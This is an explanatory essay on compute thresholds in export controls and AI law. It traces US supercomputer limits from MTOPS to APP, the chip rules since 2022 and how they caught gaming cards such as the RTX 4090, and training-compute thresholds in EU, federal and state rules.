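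The forecast behind the 2002 increase was wrong. Industry representatives told officials that servers with 32 Itanium processors, a new Intel chip, would be sold in large numbers from early 2002. Such a server comes close to 190,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that auditors contacted the ten manufacturers named in the President's report and found that only one, Unisys, made one. Several others had no plans to, because they saw no software or customers for such a powerful machine. The Commerce Department hadn't studied supply itself, on the grounds that industry had already made its case informally.

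Defense Department officials told GAO that the figure of 190,000 was based on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on military uses. The department's data showed that computers at or below that speed met 98 percent of its military computing needs. By the standard of the Stanford study, computers that could no longer be controlled were now fast enough for almost all military uses.

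Faster chips explain only part of the jump from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The first limit was based on an eight-processor computer with about 3,300 MTOPS per processor, and the second on a 32-processor server with about 5,900. Each processor was 1.8 times as fast, but officials had also switched from a modest server to a large one with four times as many processors. Even when a rule "keeps pace with technology", someone has to decide which product to base it on, and companies that sell larger machines have an obvious interest in that decision.

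Some experts GAO consulted suggested adjusting the limit automatically. It could follow actual sales of mass-produced processors, or the government could require licences only for computers fast enough for the TOP500 list of supercomputers. Either index would have avoided the Itanium mistake, because both count hardware that already exists. But one official objected that the sales index ignored national security, and a ranking ignores it too. An index can keep a rule from covering ordinary computers, but it doesn't show whether the computers it releases are dangerous.

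### The Power Mac G4

The controls briefly applied to a consumer computer in 1999. On 31 August Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer whose 450 MHz version was rated at 2,775 MTOPS according to TechJunkie, fourteen times the 1992 threshold for a supercomputer. Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* recounts that Steve Jobs, who ran Apple, announced that the US government had classified the G4 as a supercomputer and prohibited its export to over 50 nations. Apple's television advertisement claimed that "a personal computer has been classified as a weapon" and that the Pentagon wanted to keep it out of the wrong hands, according to the transcript in Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4*.

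The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), which took effect four weeks before the G4's launch, let civilian buyers in tier 3 buy computers below 12,300 MTOPS without a licence. In that tier, only military buyers and those linked to weapons programmes needed a licence for a G4. The Commerce Department ran these controls, which covered civilian goods with possible military uses, while weapons came under a separate set of rules. The 1996 rule had already removed the word "supercomputer" from the regulations.

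The export controls caused a real problem for Apple. The 1998 Act required exporters to notify the government before every sale of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and officials then had ten days to object. A company can give notice for a few large machines a year, but hardly for every unit of a product it sells in shops. MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000) quotes an Associated Press report that Apple could not market the G4 in more than 50 countries until the rules changed in January 2000.

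By the time Apple launched the G4, the government had already given up on controlling computers of that class. The August rule describes machines of 6,500 MTOPS or less, more than twice the G4's rating, as "uncontrollable" because they were so widely available. But the notification threshold stayed at 2,000 MTOPS until 23 January 2000, because the law required a 180-day wait after the President reported to Congress. If ordinary computers double in speed every year, they get about 40 percent faster in 180 days. This is a small example of a rule covering harmless consumer products because it could not be changed as quickly as the technology improved.

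### Clusters of ordinary computers

By 2000 a foreign laboratory could buy many slower computers, each below the limit, and link them into a cluster instead of buying one fast computer. In an audit that year, GAO reported clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS built from readily available parts, two and a half times the limit of 28,000. The audit included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective. Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

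Both the parts and the knowledge were widely available. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost, according to Livermore, and universities around the world taught the programming methods. Officials considered controlling the network equipment instead, but many countries made it, and the industry thought only some of the most advanced products could be controlled.

Running a cluster was harder than building one. Supercomputer makers supplied software that scheduled hundreds of jobs and moved data between processors, disks and archives, but owners of home-made clusters had to do much of this by hand. Livermore estimated that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best parallel supercomputers. It also noted that the extra work might be less of a problem for countries such as India and China, which had plenty of cheap skilled labour, than it was for American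 laboratories.

Some programs didn't suit clusters. If each step of a calculation depends on the last, extra processors have to wait. Battlefield computing may also require answers faster than a loosely linked system can provide them. The Defense Department concluded in an October 2001 analysis that a cluster was not equivalent to a single high-performance computer, while the State Department maintained that clusters had made effective control impossible. Both could be right about different programs, so the controls probably still had some effect on programs that were hard to divide among processors.

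The figure of 70,000 MTOPS deserves some caution for the same reason. GAO itself warned against multiplying one machine's rating by the number of machines, because this ignores the time they spend sharing out tasks and exchanging results. Even for a single computer, MTOPS depended mostly on the processor's clock rate and left out how quickly data reached the processor from memory. Experts who met in December 1997 found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two, but they still considered MTOPS usable for a single processor. By 2000, government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS was no longer valid.

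The government kept using it for more than five years. In January 2001 President Clinton said he would support ending the controls because there was no meaningful standard, but the 1998 Act required them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that part of the Act.

Changing the international limit also required other countries to agree. The United States had raised its own limit to 190,000 MTOPS, but the limit for the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, remained at 28,000. The group revised its list in December 2002, and the United States adopted the change in its regulations a year later, according to *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the renamed licensing office.

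### Adjusted Peak Performance

In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance, or APP. The new measure counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits. For each processor, the exporter takes the peak speed *R* in teraflops and multiplies it by a weight *W*:

APP = *W*₁*R*₁ + *W*₂*R*₂ + …

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The new limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops corresponded to a peak of about 0.83 teraflops for a vector machine and 2.5 teraflops for any other.

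The change to APP was meant to fix two problems with MTOPS. MTOPS counted the short-number operations that cheap processors had begun to use for sound and video, which overstated the scientific ability of ordinary computers by up to a factor of two. It also gave no extra weight to vector supercomputers, which outperformed their ratings on important military programs. With APP, the government could concentrate on expensive, specialised machines that few companies made.

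The Bureau set the new limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary parts already appeared on the TOP500 list. System X, Virginia Tech's cluster of Apple desktops, would have rated about 5.3 weighted teraflops, seven times the limit. Each desktop was far below the limit, so Apple could have exported them all. The better formula therefore did not stop buyers from linking small machines.

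The 2006 rule also corrected an old oversight. A provision on how quickly officials had to process licence applications still used a limit of 500 MTOPS from the mid-1990s, because they had forgotten to change it each time they raised the main limit. By 2006, a new desktop ran at more than ten times that speed. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) again found that the President's report did not fully answer the law's three questions.

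Later amendments raised the limit in steps, to 70 weighted teraflops in 2023, 93 times the 2006 figure. Over that period the limit doubled on average about every two and a half years, much more slowly than in the 1990s.

A limit on Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) barely affects consumer AI hardware. The RTX 5090, a gaming card from 2025, has a 64-bit peak of 1.64 teraflops. At a weight of 0.3, that comes to 0.49 weighted teraflops, which is below the supercomputer limit of 2006. Using 64-bit arithmetic kept the rule from covering consumer products, but it also made the rule a poor guide to a chip's value for AI. The chip export rules introduced since 2022 use other measures.

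### What the controls achieved

The Commerce Department rarely denied a licence. In the 1995 fiscal year, it approved 395 applications to export high-performance computers and denied one. After the threshold rose in 1996, it approved 42 and denied six in one year. In 2001 it received 16 applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, including six for China. These figures understate the effect of the controls because they leave out sales that companies never attempted, but they suggest that licensing served mainly to keep records and attach conditions.

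Those conditions were difficult to enforce. American officials could visit a computer after delivery and confirm that it was where the buyer had said. They generally couldn't tell what it was calculating, because they weren't trained to examine its internal records. China allowed no visits until 1998 and afterwards decided when they took place. By January 2002, the backlog of checks in China had reached about 700, although some of the computers were by then too slow for the rules to cover.

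In the late 1990s Russia's nuclear weapons centre at Sarov obtained 16 IBM computers without a licence. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million, but Russia kept the computers. After two years of negotiation it agreed only to move them to a commercial centre in the same town. In China, American officials found a Sun Microsystems computer at a military research institute in Changsha, reportedly after a Hong Kong distributor had sold it without a licence. It went back to the United States in 1997. Enforcement in these cases depended on someone discovering the machines, and nobody knows how many others went undiscovered.

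Whether the controls delayed foreign weapons programmes is uncertain. In 1998 various observers thought Russia was three to ten years behind the West in building computers, but its programme had also suffered from economic problems and a lack of customers. GAO reported in 2002 that some countries of concern had difficulty building computers as fast as those the new limit would let them buy, which suggests that the controls still kept some computing power from them. GAO had recommended in 1998 that the Defense Department study how such countries used fast computers and what threat this posed, but the department had not done so by 2002. The controls probably caused some delay at the high end, though its length is unknown. Even Tianhe-1A, the Chinese machine that led the TOP500 list in late 2010, used mostly American processors.

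The cost to American industry also seems to have been modest, at least by the end. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software for China were worth $35 million in the 2004 fiscal year. Total US exports of computers and components to all countries were $24 billion in 2004. These figures date from after the large increases in the limit, so they are weak evidence of what the controls cost in the mid-1990s.

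### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI rules share several of the weaknesses that damaged the supercomputer controls. Buyers can link many permitted devices, a measure of speed can stop reflecting useful performance, and officials depend on companies to tell them which products are coming. Inspectors who find a cluster still have to work out what it is doing.

The main difference is how much computing the dangerous activity needs. Designing a given weapon took a roughly fixed amount. The designers of the F-22, the most advanced American fighter of its day, used a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer. By 2004 most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so no limit on fast computers could have kept the Cray's level of performance from anyone. Each time the government raised the limit, it gave up control over more of the military uses it had wanted to protect.

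The most capable AI models, by contrast, keep needing more computing power, so a regulator can raise an AI threshold as hardware improves and still cover the leading developers. A danger that requires only a fixed level of ability poses a problem much closer to that of the F-22.

Defense officials told GAO that weapons designers used more powerful computers when they were available, and then solved harder problems more quickly. An Energy Department study found that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese designers look for gaps in their nuclear weapons programme. But a country making its first simple bomb needed only personal computers, so controls on fast computers could not prevent a basic programme, though they could slow an advanced one.

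Nuclear weapons had a second barrier that AI may lack. Useful simulations depended on secret programs and data from real explosions, so a country without them gained little from a fast computer. The Commerce Department argued more generally that fast computers alone would not improve a country's military industry. But someone using a released AI model doesn't need the data or the cluster used to train it.

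AI controls start from a stronger position in one respect. The processors of 2000 were mass-market products that companies expected to make in the tens of thousands per month, and the equipment for linking them was cheap and available everywhere. Today a few firms make the leading data-centre chips, which have much faster connections than consumer cards. Small groups can already pool ordinary machines for some AI training, but slow links still limit them. A regulator can therefore try to control data-centre chips and leave consumer cards alone, as long as the two remain different enough. This separation is hardest to maintain for the most powerful gaming cards, because Nvidia builds its gaming cards and data-centre chips on closely related designs.

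## Gaming cards under the chip export rules since 2022

In November 2023, American export controls on AI chips began to cover a gaming card, the RTX 4090, then Nvidia's fastest card for home computers. It scored about 10 percent above the speed limit in a new rule aimed at China's military use of AI. Unlike the Power Mac G4 of 1999, it exceeded the main limit.

### How the rules score a chip

The United States began restricting exports of AI chips in October 2022. The first rule covered a chip only if it had a speed score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition picked out chips suited to big clusters. The RTX 4090 went on sale five days after the government announced the rule. It scored above 4,800, but its connection ran at only about a tenth of the threshold speed, so exporters needed no licence.

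Nvidia then made versions of its data-centre chips for China with slower connections and the same arithmetic speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) concluded that some chips outside its controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 it dropped the connection test, kept the figure of 4,800, and defined the score more precisely as total processing performance, or TPP:

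TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each of these multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, as data sheets do, so an exporter can usually get the score by multiplying the data-sheet speed by the number of bits. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip handles several formats, its highest score counts.

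The RTX 4090 performs about 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

660 × 8 = 5,280

A news report, *Nvidia launches China-specific RTX 4090D Dragon GPU*, gives the exact score as 5,286.

Nvidia's A100 data-centre chip of 2020, which performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, has a TPP of 4,992. The government set its threshold just below that score. By this measure, consumer hardware caught up in two and a half years, when a gaming card with a launch price of $1,599 passed the same threshold. The A100 was still much better for training large models because it had more memory and about ten times the connection speed, but TPP measures neither.

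The 2023 rule added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with advanced transistors. With a limit on TPP alone, a buyer could replace one large chip with several small ones of the same quality. The density limit also covers small chips, but only those for data centres.

| Score | Chips designed or marketed for data centres | Other chips, including gaming cards |
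|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence for China, normally refused | Advance notice |
| TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | Licence for China, normally refused | Outside the control |
| Lower density, down to 1.6 for a TPP of 2,400 or more, or 3.2 for a TPP of 1,600 or more | Advance notice | Outside the control |

Under this rule, an exporter could notify the government and ship the RTX 4090 if officials did not object within 25 days, though many reports described the card as banned. Military buyers did not qualify. The Bureau expected about 3,000 such notices a year. As with Apple's G4, this procedure is poorly suited to a product sold in shops, and Nvidia designed a slower card instead.

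### The 4090 D and the 5090 D

The restriction on the RTX 4090 took effect on 17 November 2023, Walton reported in *Maximum PC*. PC Gamer described price rises and hoarding but gave no figures, and TechPowerUp wrote that Chinese companies had bought up the remaining cards for AI work. If so, those companies thought gaming cards were worth buying for AI, but neither report shows how much of this was due to the rule and how much to demand for AI chips, which was rising everywhere.

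Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D in China at the end of December for 12,999 yuan, or about $1,828. It has fewer processing cores than the RTX 4090 and a TPP of 4,707, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'*. Gamers lost very little performance, and Connatser, in *Nvidia's made-for-China RTX 4090D is only 5% slower in gaming performance*, doubted that the restriction had achieved much.

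AI developers didn't lose much either. Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia 24GB RTX 4090D Dragon for China* pointed out that a data centre could make up the difference by installing 12 percent more cards. The extra cards also need servers and electricity, and coordinating them takes some time, so the penalty is a little higher than 12 percent, but it is still small for a company buying thousands of cards.

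In early 2025 Nvidia did the same with its next top card, the RTX 5090. According to *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance*, the Chinese version has almost the same specifications, except that Nvidia reduced its AI speed from 3,352 to 2,375 "AI TOPS". This is a marketing figure for 4-bit arithmetic. It assumes that the chip can skip half of the calculations because many of the numbers are zero, and the export rule doesn't allow that assumption. An exporter therefore has to halve the figure before multiplying by four bits:

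RTX 5090: 3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 = 6,704

RTX 5090 D: 2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750

| Card | TPP | Compared with the 4,800 line |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,286 | 10 percent above |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | 2 percent below |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 40 percent above |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 1 percent below |

To get under the limit of 4,800, Nvidia had to cut the 4090's AI speed by 11 percent and the 5090's by 29 percent. A buyer would need 41 percent more 5090 D cards to match a given number of 5090s. If the limit stays at 4,800, Nvidia will have to cut more from each new generation, and Chinese buyers will see no improvement in the AI speed of their gaming cards.

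The 5090 D also suggests that a manufacturer can, to some extent, limit a card's AI performance without hurting its gaming performance, since Nvidia slowed the AI arithmetic but not the graphics. But Nvidia kept the card's 32 gigabytes of memory, which often matters more than arithmetic speed for running a trained model. A later version, the 5090 D V2, has 24 gigabytes. In a Russian review, *Обзор видеоускорителя Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2*, Воробьев (2026) found the V2 only about 5 percent slower than the RTX 5090 in games at high resolutions, and judged that its limits mattered mainly for work with modern AI models.

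These are all the most expensive gaming cards of their generation, so they don't indicate well when ordinary cards will reach the threshold. The RTX 5080, the next card down, scores about 3,600 and would have to be a third faster. The 4090 case can't establish whether the rule held back Chinese AI, because nobody has published figures on how many cards went into AI clusters and what their owners would otherwise have used. The case does show that a compute threshold can affect a consumer product almost immediately, and that the manufacturer can get back under the threshold within weeks.

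Even specialists have trouble following the rules. In April 2024 Tom's Hardware wrongly reported that a revision had banned the 4090 D for exceeding 70 weighted teraflops. That limit applies to Adjusted Peak Performance, the 64-bit measure for whole computers, and the 4090 D reaches only 1.15 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic. Tom's Hardware withdrew the claim, and PC Gamer also corrected its report, *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China*.

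### Telling a gaming card from a data-centre chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to control chips for training large AI models, which it linked to weapons design, cyberattacks and military planning, but not ordinary graphics cards, which it expected to get faster. It wrote that it had exempted non-datacenter chips with a performance score below 4,800 so that the wider limits would "not increasingly control certain non-datacenter ICs" (integrated circuits). Because that threshold is fixed, the exemption will not cover consumer cards that reach it.

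Below that number, how the rules treat a chip depends largely on how the company describes it. The chip in the RTX 4090 D has an area of about 609 square millimetres, so its performance density is 4,707 ÷ 609, or about 7.7, well above the limit of 5.92 for data-centre chips. If Nvidia sold the same chip for data centres, it would need a licence that officials normally refuse. This is realistic, since Nvidia has used the same design in data-centre cards such as the L40. The Bureau of Industry and Security evidently saw this problem, because it asked the public how to define the exempt chips more specifically.

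The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, answered in *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024) that the problem of distinguishing the two kinds of chip is "to some extent intractable". According to CNAS, training a leading general-purpose model at reasonable cost took thousands or tens of thousands of controlled chips, and a purchase on that scale is fairly easy to police. But a leading specialised model, such as one that predicts protein sequences or steers a robot, took only tens or hundreds, and developers could also build such models fairly cheaply on gaming cards. Some of the military uses that worried the Bureau were therefore possible with either kind of chip, which limits what a better definition could achieve.

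Connection speed distinguishes gaming cards from chips built for the largest training runs. The 2022 rule used it as a criterion, which left gaming cards unrestricted without having to define a data centre, but also let through Nvidia's slightly modified data-centre chips. The 2023 rule restricted those chips, but also the RTX 4090, a gaming card. Officials therefore have to choose between missing some data-centre chips and restricting some gaming cards.

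Other general-purpose products besides gaming cards have crossed the limits. *A Growing Yard*, an analysis from CSET at Georgetown University, found that three Tachyum server processors might need a full licence for China, "whether BIS intended this or not". Another 13 processors, from Intel's Xeon data-centre line, appeared to need advance notice.

Workstation cards, which companies sell to engineers and designers, fall between the two categories. In October 2026 three Chinese technology companies ordered over three million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, worth more than $35 billion at list price, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). That is roughly $11,700 per card. The companies wanted the most powerful Nvidia product they could legally obtain, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba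 & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore*.

*Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia may fill only 5 to 10 percent of the orders. Even that would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards. If each has a TPP just under 4,800, its peak 16-bit speed is at most 300 trillion operations per second, close to an A100's. At that maximum, the cards together would have about five to eleven times the arithmetic speed of the 27,000 A100s that could train a model of GPT-4's size in three months. Slow connections between cards would waste much of that speed in training, but less in running finished models.

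### Why the limits changed

Faster consumer hardware explains little of how the government changed its chip limits after 2022. In the 1990s, officials raised the supercomputer limit each time ordinary computers caught up. The 2023 rule kept the performance limit of 4,800 even though the RTX 4090 exceeded it, and gave gaming cards a separate procedure.

A rule of January 2025 went further by requiring licences for AI chips almost worldwide, with quotas for many countries. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that it covered mainstream products "for both data center and consumer products" (SIA, 2025). The US-China Business Council complained that other recent chip rules had mistakenly covered consumer-grade technology, and asked for a sliding scale that would follow advances in chips (USCBC, 2025). The RTX 4090 shows that their complaint had some basis, though both groups represent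 companies that want to sell more abroad. The government withdrew the worldwide rule in May 2025, after a change of president (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*).

The largest relaxation came in January 2026 and concerned data-centre chips. Officials had normally refused licences to sell these chips to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they consider each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters still need a licence for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and officials still normally refuse licences for those with a TPP of 21,000 or more.

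The new limits accommodate specific products, and the rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than twice the RTX 5090's score. The conditions mostly protect American customers. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States, and the exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test samples of the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

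Trade and diplomacy are a more plausible explanation for this than what a home computer can do. President Trump had announced the H200 sales in December 2025, with 25 percent of the proceeds to go to the US government. Nvidia calls the remaining limits "outdated", which is partly an argument about technology, but the company has an obvious interest in making it.

Chinese policy also affects supply. After reports that China had banned the 5090 D V2, the Chinese card maker Colorful denied that any ban had existed (Mujtaba, 2026, *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*). Whether a Chinese buyer can get a particular gaming card therefore depends on US and Chinese policy and Nvidia's production plans, as well as the card's speed.

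By November 2026 American policy was turning to computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that Nvidia's partners faced a quota of 51 percent non-Chinese customers. A week later Morales (2026), in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, described an interim Commerce Department rule against "foreign actors" using advanced American computing technology, while a bill was pending in the Senate. Controls on who uses a chip don't become outdated when gaming cards get faster, but they require cloud companies to identify their customers, and they can't be enforced against someone who runs a model on a card at home.

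## Training-compute thresholds in law and how they are updated

Training-compute thresholds apply to the total computation used to train a model, so a faster gaming card cannot cross one as it could a limit on chip speed. But as chips get cheaper, more developers can afford training runs above the threshold. Legislators in Europe and America have prepared for this with laws that differ most in who may change the threshold and for what reason.

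### The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained on more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

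The compute threshold creates only a presumption. A developer whose model exceeds it can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because it has a great many users.

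Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" make this necessary, but it doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it. Heim and Koessler suspect that the mention of hardware reflects a misunderstanding, because more efficient hardware doesn't make a model trained on 10²⁵ FLOP any more dangerous. They infer that the threshold is meant to rise as the most advanced models improve, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of these models. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) supports this reading, since it states that updates should ensure that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models".

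The Commission has been slow to use this power. In July 2025, the regulatory news service MLex reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September (Bertuzzi, 2025). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among those priorities. But in April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although it expected to enforce the rules from August.

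Changing the threshold takes months because the Commission does it through a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the member states can block within three months, or six if they ask for more time. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they more than double in six months. In 1999, a wait of about the same length, 180 days, kept Apple's G4 under notification rules.

Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For a model trained on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, which cost about $7 million to rent in 2024. If the company can't find out how much compute the original took, the limit is a third of the legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP or $2.3 million. Most people who adapt a downloaded model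 spend far less than either amount. More of them will exceed the limit as chips get cheaper, although the limit will also rise as original models get larger.

### Three lines in the US order of 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. When the order appeared, no known model had been trained with that many. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

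The order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. This is the only training threshold that consumer hardware is already close to. At the speed assumed earlier, one RTX 5090 would take about 40 years to perform 10²³ operations, so 40 cards, which would have cost $80,000 at the launch price, could do it in a year. If card speed doubles every 2.3 years, a single card will be able to perform that many operations in a year by the late 2030s, well before the 2050s date for the EU's general threshold.

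As of July 2024, only one biological model had an estimated training compute above 10²³ operations. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute is a good measure for such models. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a useful threshold would cover many small laboratories, and data quality matters much more to what the tools can do. A lower threshold therefore doesn't solve the problem for biology, because it would apply in the range where hardware prices matter most and would rely on a weaker link between compute and danger.

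The order also covered any cluster in a single data centre with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Harned points out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that developers are learning to train across several sites, each of which could stay below such a threshold. The number format matters here too. Reaching 10²⁰ would take about 480,000 RTX 5090s at their 16-bit speed, but only about 60,000 at their 4-bit speed.

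Training thresholds ignore the length of the numbers used in each operation, a weakness that gets little attention. The EU Act counts a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, while the US chip rules multiply speed by number length, so a 4-bit operation counts for a quarter as much. If developers train more with short numbers, they will reach the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations sooner without necessarily building better models. The Act also mentions only floating-point operations, while the US order counted whole-number operations as well. Heim and Koessler recommend the broader wording in case future chips rely on whole-number arithmetic.

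The order required the Secretary of Commerce to update all these thresholds "as needed on a regular basis". Heim and Koessler thought this should mean a review every couple of months. The order lasted less than fifteen months, so nobody can tell how the updating would have worked.

### California and New York add a test of size

California's first attempt, the bill SB 1047, set thresholds for both compute and cost. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the final text covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered a modified version of such a model if the modification took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

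The bill's $100 million cost test would have raised its effective threshold every year as chips got cheaper, without anyone amending it. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10²⁶ operations, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2024. If computing per dollar grew 49 percent a year, the recent rate for AI chips, the same sum would buy about 3.2 × 10²⁶ in 2026. Both figures exceed 10²⁶, so the cost test would have determined which models the bill covered.

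SB 53, the law that California did pass, took effect in January 2026 and uses a revenue test instead. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. Only companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risks. As chips get cheaper, more developers will have to meet the basic requirements, but only large companies will need a plan. A small, well-funded laboratory could therefore train a very capable model without one if it doesn't yet earn much. State officials must advise the legislature every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to change these definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

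New York's RAISE Act originally used cost tests like those in SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments introduced California's $500 million revenue test. The act's duties begin in January 2027.

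### The rule that followed open models

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide export rule issued that January, covered the weights of AI models as well as chips. It would have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model, meaning one whose developer had not published them, if its training took 10²⁶ operations or more. Officials would normally have refused licences for most countries, but the threshold never came into use.

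The Bureau gave two reasons for choosing 10²⁶. Government experts expected models trained with that much compute to make dangerous activities, such as developing weapons, significantly easier. Models trained with less were already stored all over the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controls on them "would be ineffective". The Stanford study of supercomputers had used the same two tests thirty years earlier, considering how much computing power was dangerous and how much a government could still control.

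The threshold could move because of a note attached to the rule. If *C* is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks, then

threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ and *C*

If a company had published a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, the threshold would have risen to that number, and a closed model trained on 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer have needed a licence. The Bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download. Developers who adapted a published model also had an allowance of 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the threshold, whichever was higher. In this example, they could have used 7.5 × 10²⁵.

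Cheaper chips would have affected this threshold only indirectly, by helping someone train and publish a better model. The formula has a problem when algorithms improve. The Bureau explained that closed models are exempt if they are less *powerful* than the best published one, but the note compares *operations*. If an efficient developer publishes an excellent model trained on 10²⁵ operations, and *C* is therefore low, the threshold stays at 10²⁶. An older closed model trained on 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations could then need a licence even though anyone can download a better one. Under the rule, two government bodies would have had to work out *C*, and their answer would have depended on whose training methods they assumed.

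If models at the 10²⁶ threshold help people build weapons, they will still do so after someone publishes one, yet the formula would have lifted the export control at that point. That makes sense for an export control, which is pointless once the goods are available everywhere. But a law that requires safety tests shouldn't copy the formula, because a closed model can still do harm after a better open one exists.

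The government withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before exporters had to start complying, so there is no record of how often it would have updated the threshold.

| Rule | Training threshold | Effect of cheaper chips | Who can change the threshold | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | More developers covered | The Commission, unless Parliament or member states object | Enforceable since August 2026 |
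| US order of 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biology | More developers covered | The Secretary of Commerce | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US diffusion rule | At least 10²⁶ | More developers covered, until open models catch up | Rises with the best published model | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶, and $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | More developers under the lighter duties only | The legislature, with yearly advice | In force since January 2026 |
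| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ and $500 million in revenue | Few new developers, because of the revenue test | The legislature | Duties begin in January 2027 |

### When to raise a threshold and when to lower it

Cheaper chips and better algorithms both reduce the cost of training. Heim and Koessler see cheaper chips as a reason to raise a compute threshold, because more developers come under the rule while the risk at a given number of FLOP stays the same. They see better algorithms as a reason to lower it, because better algorithms increase that risk.

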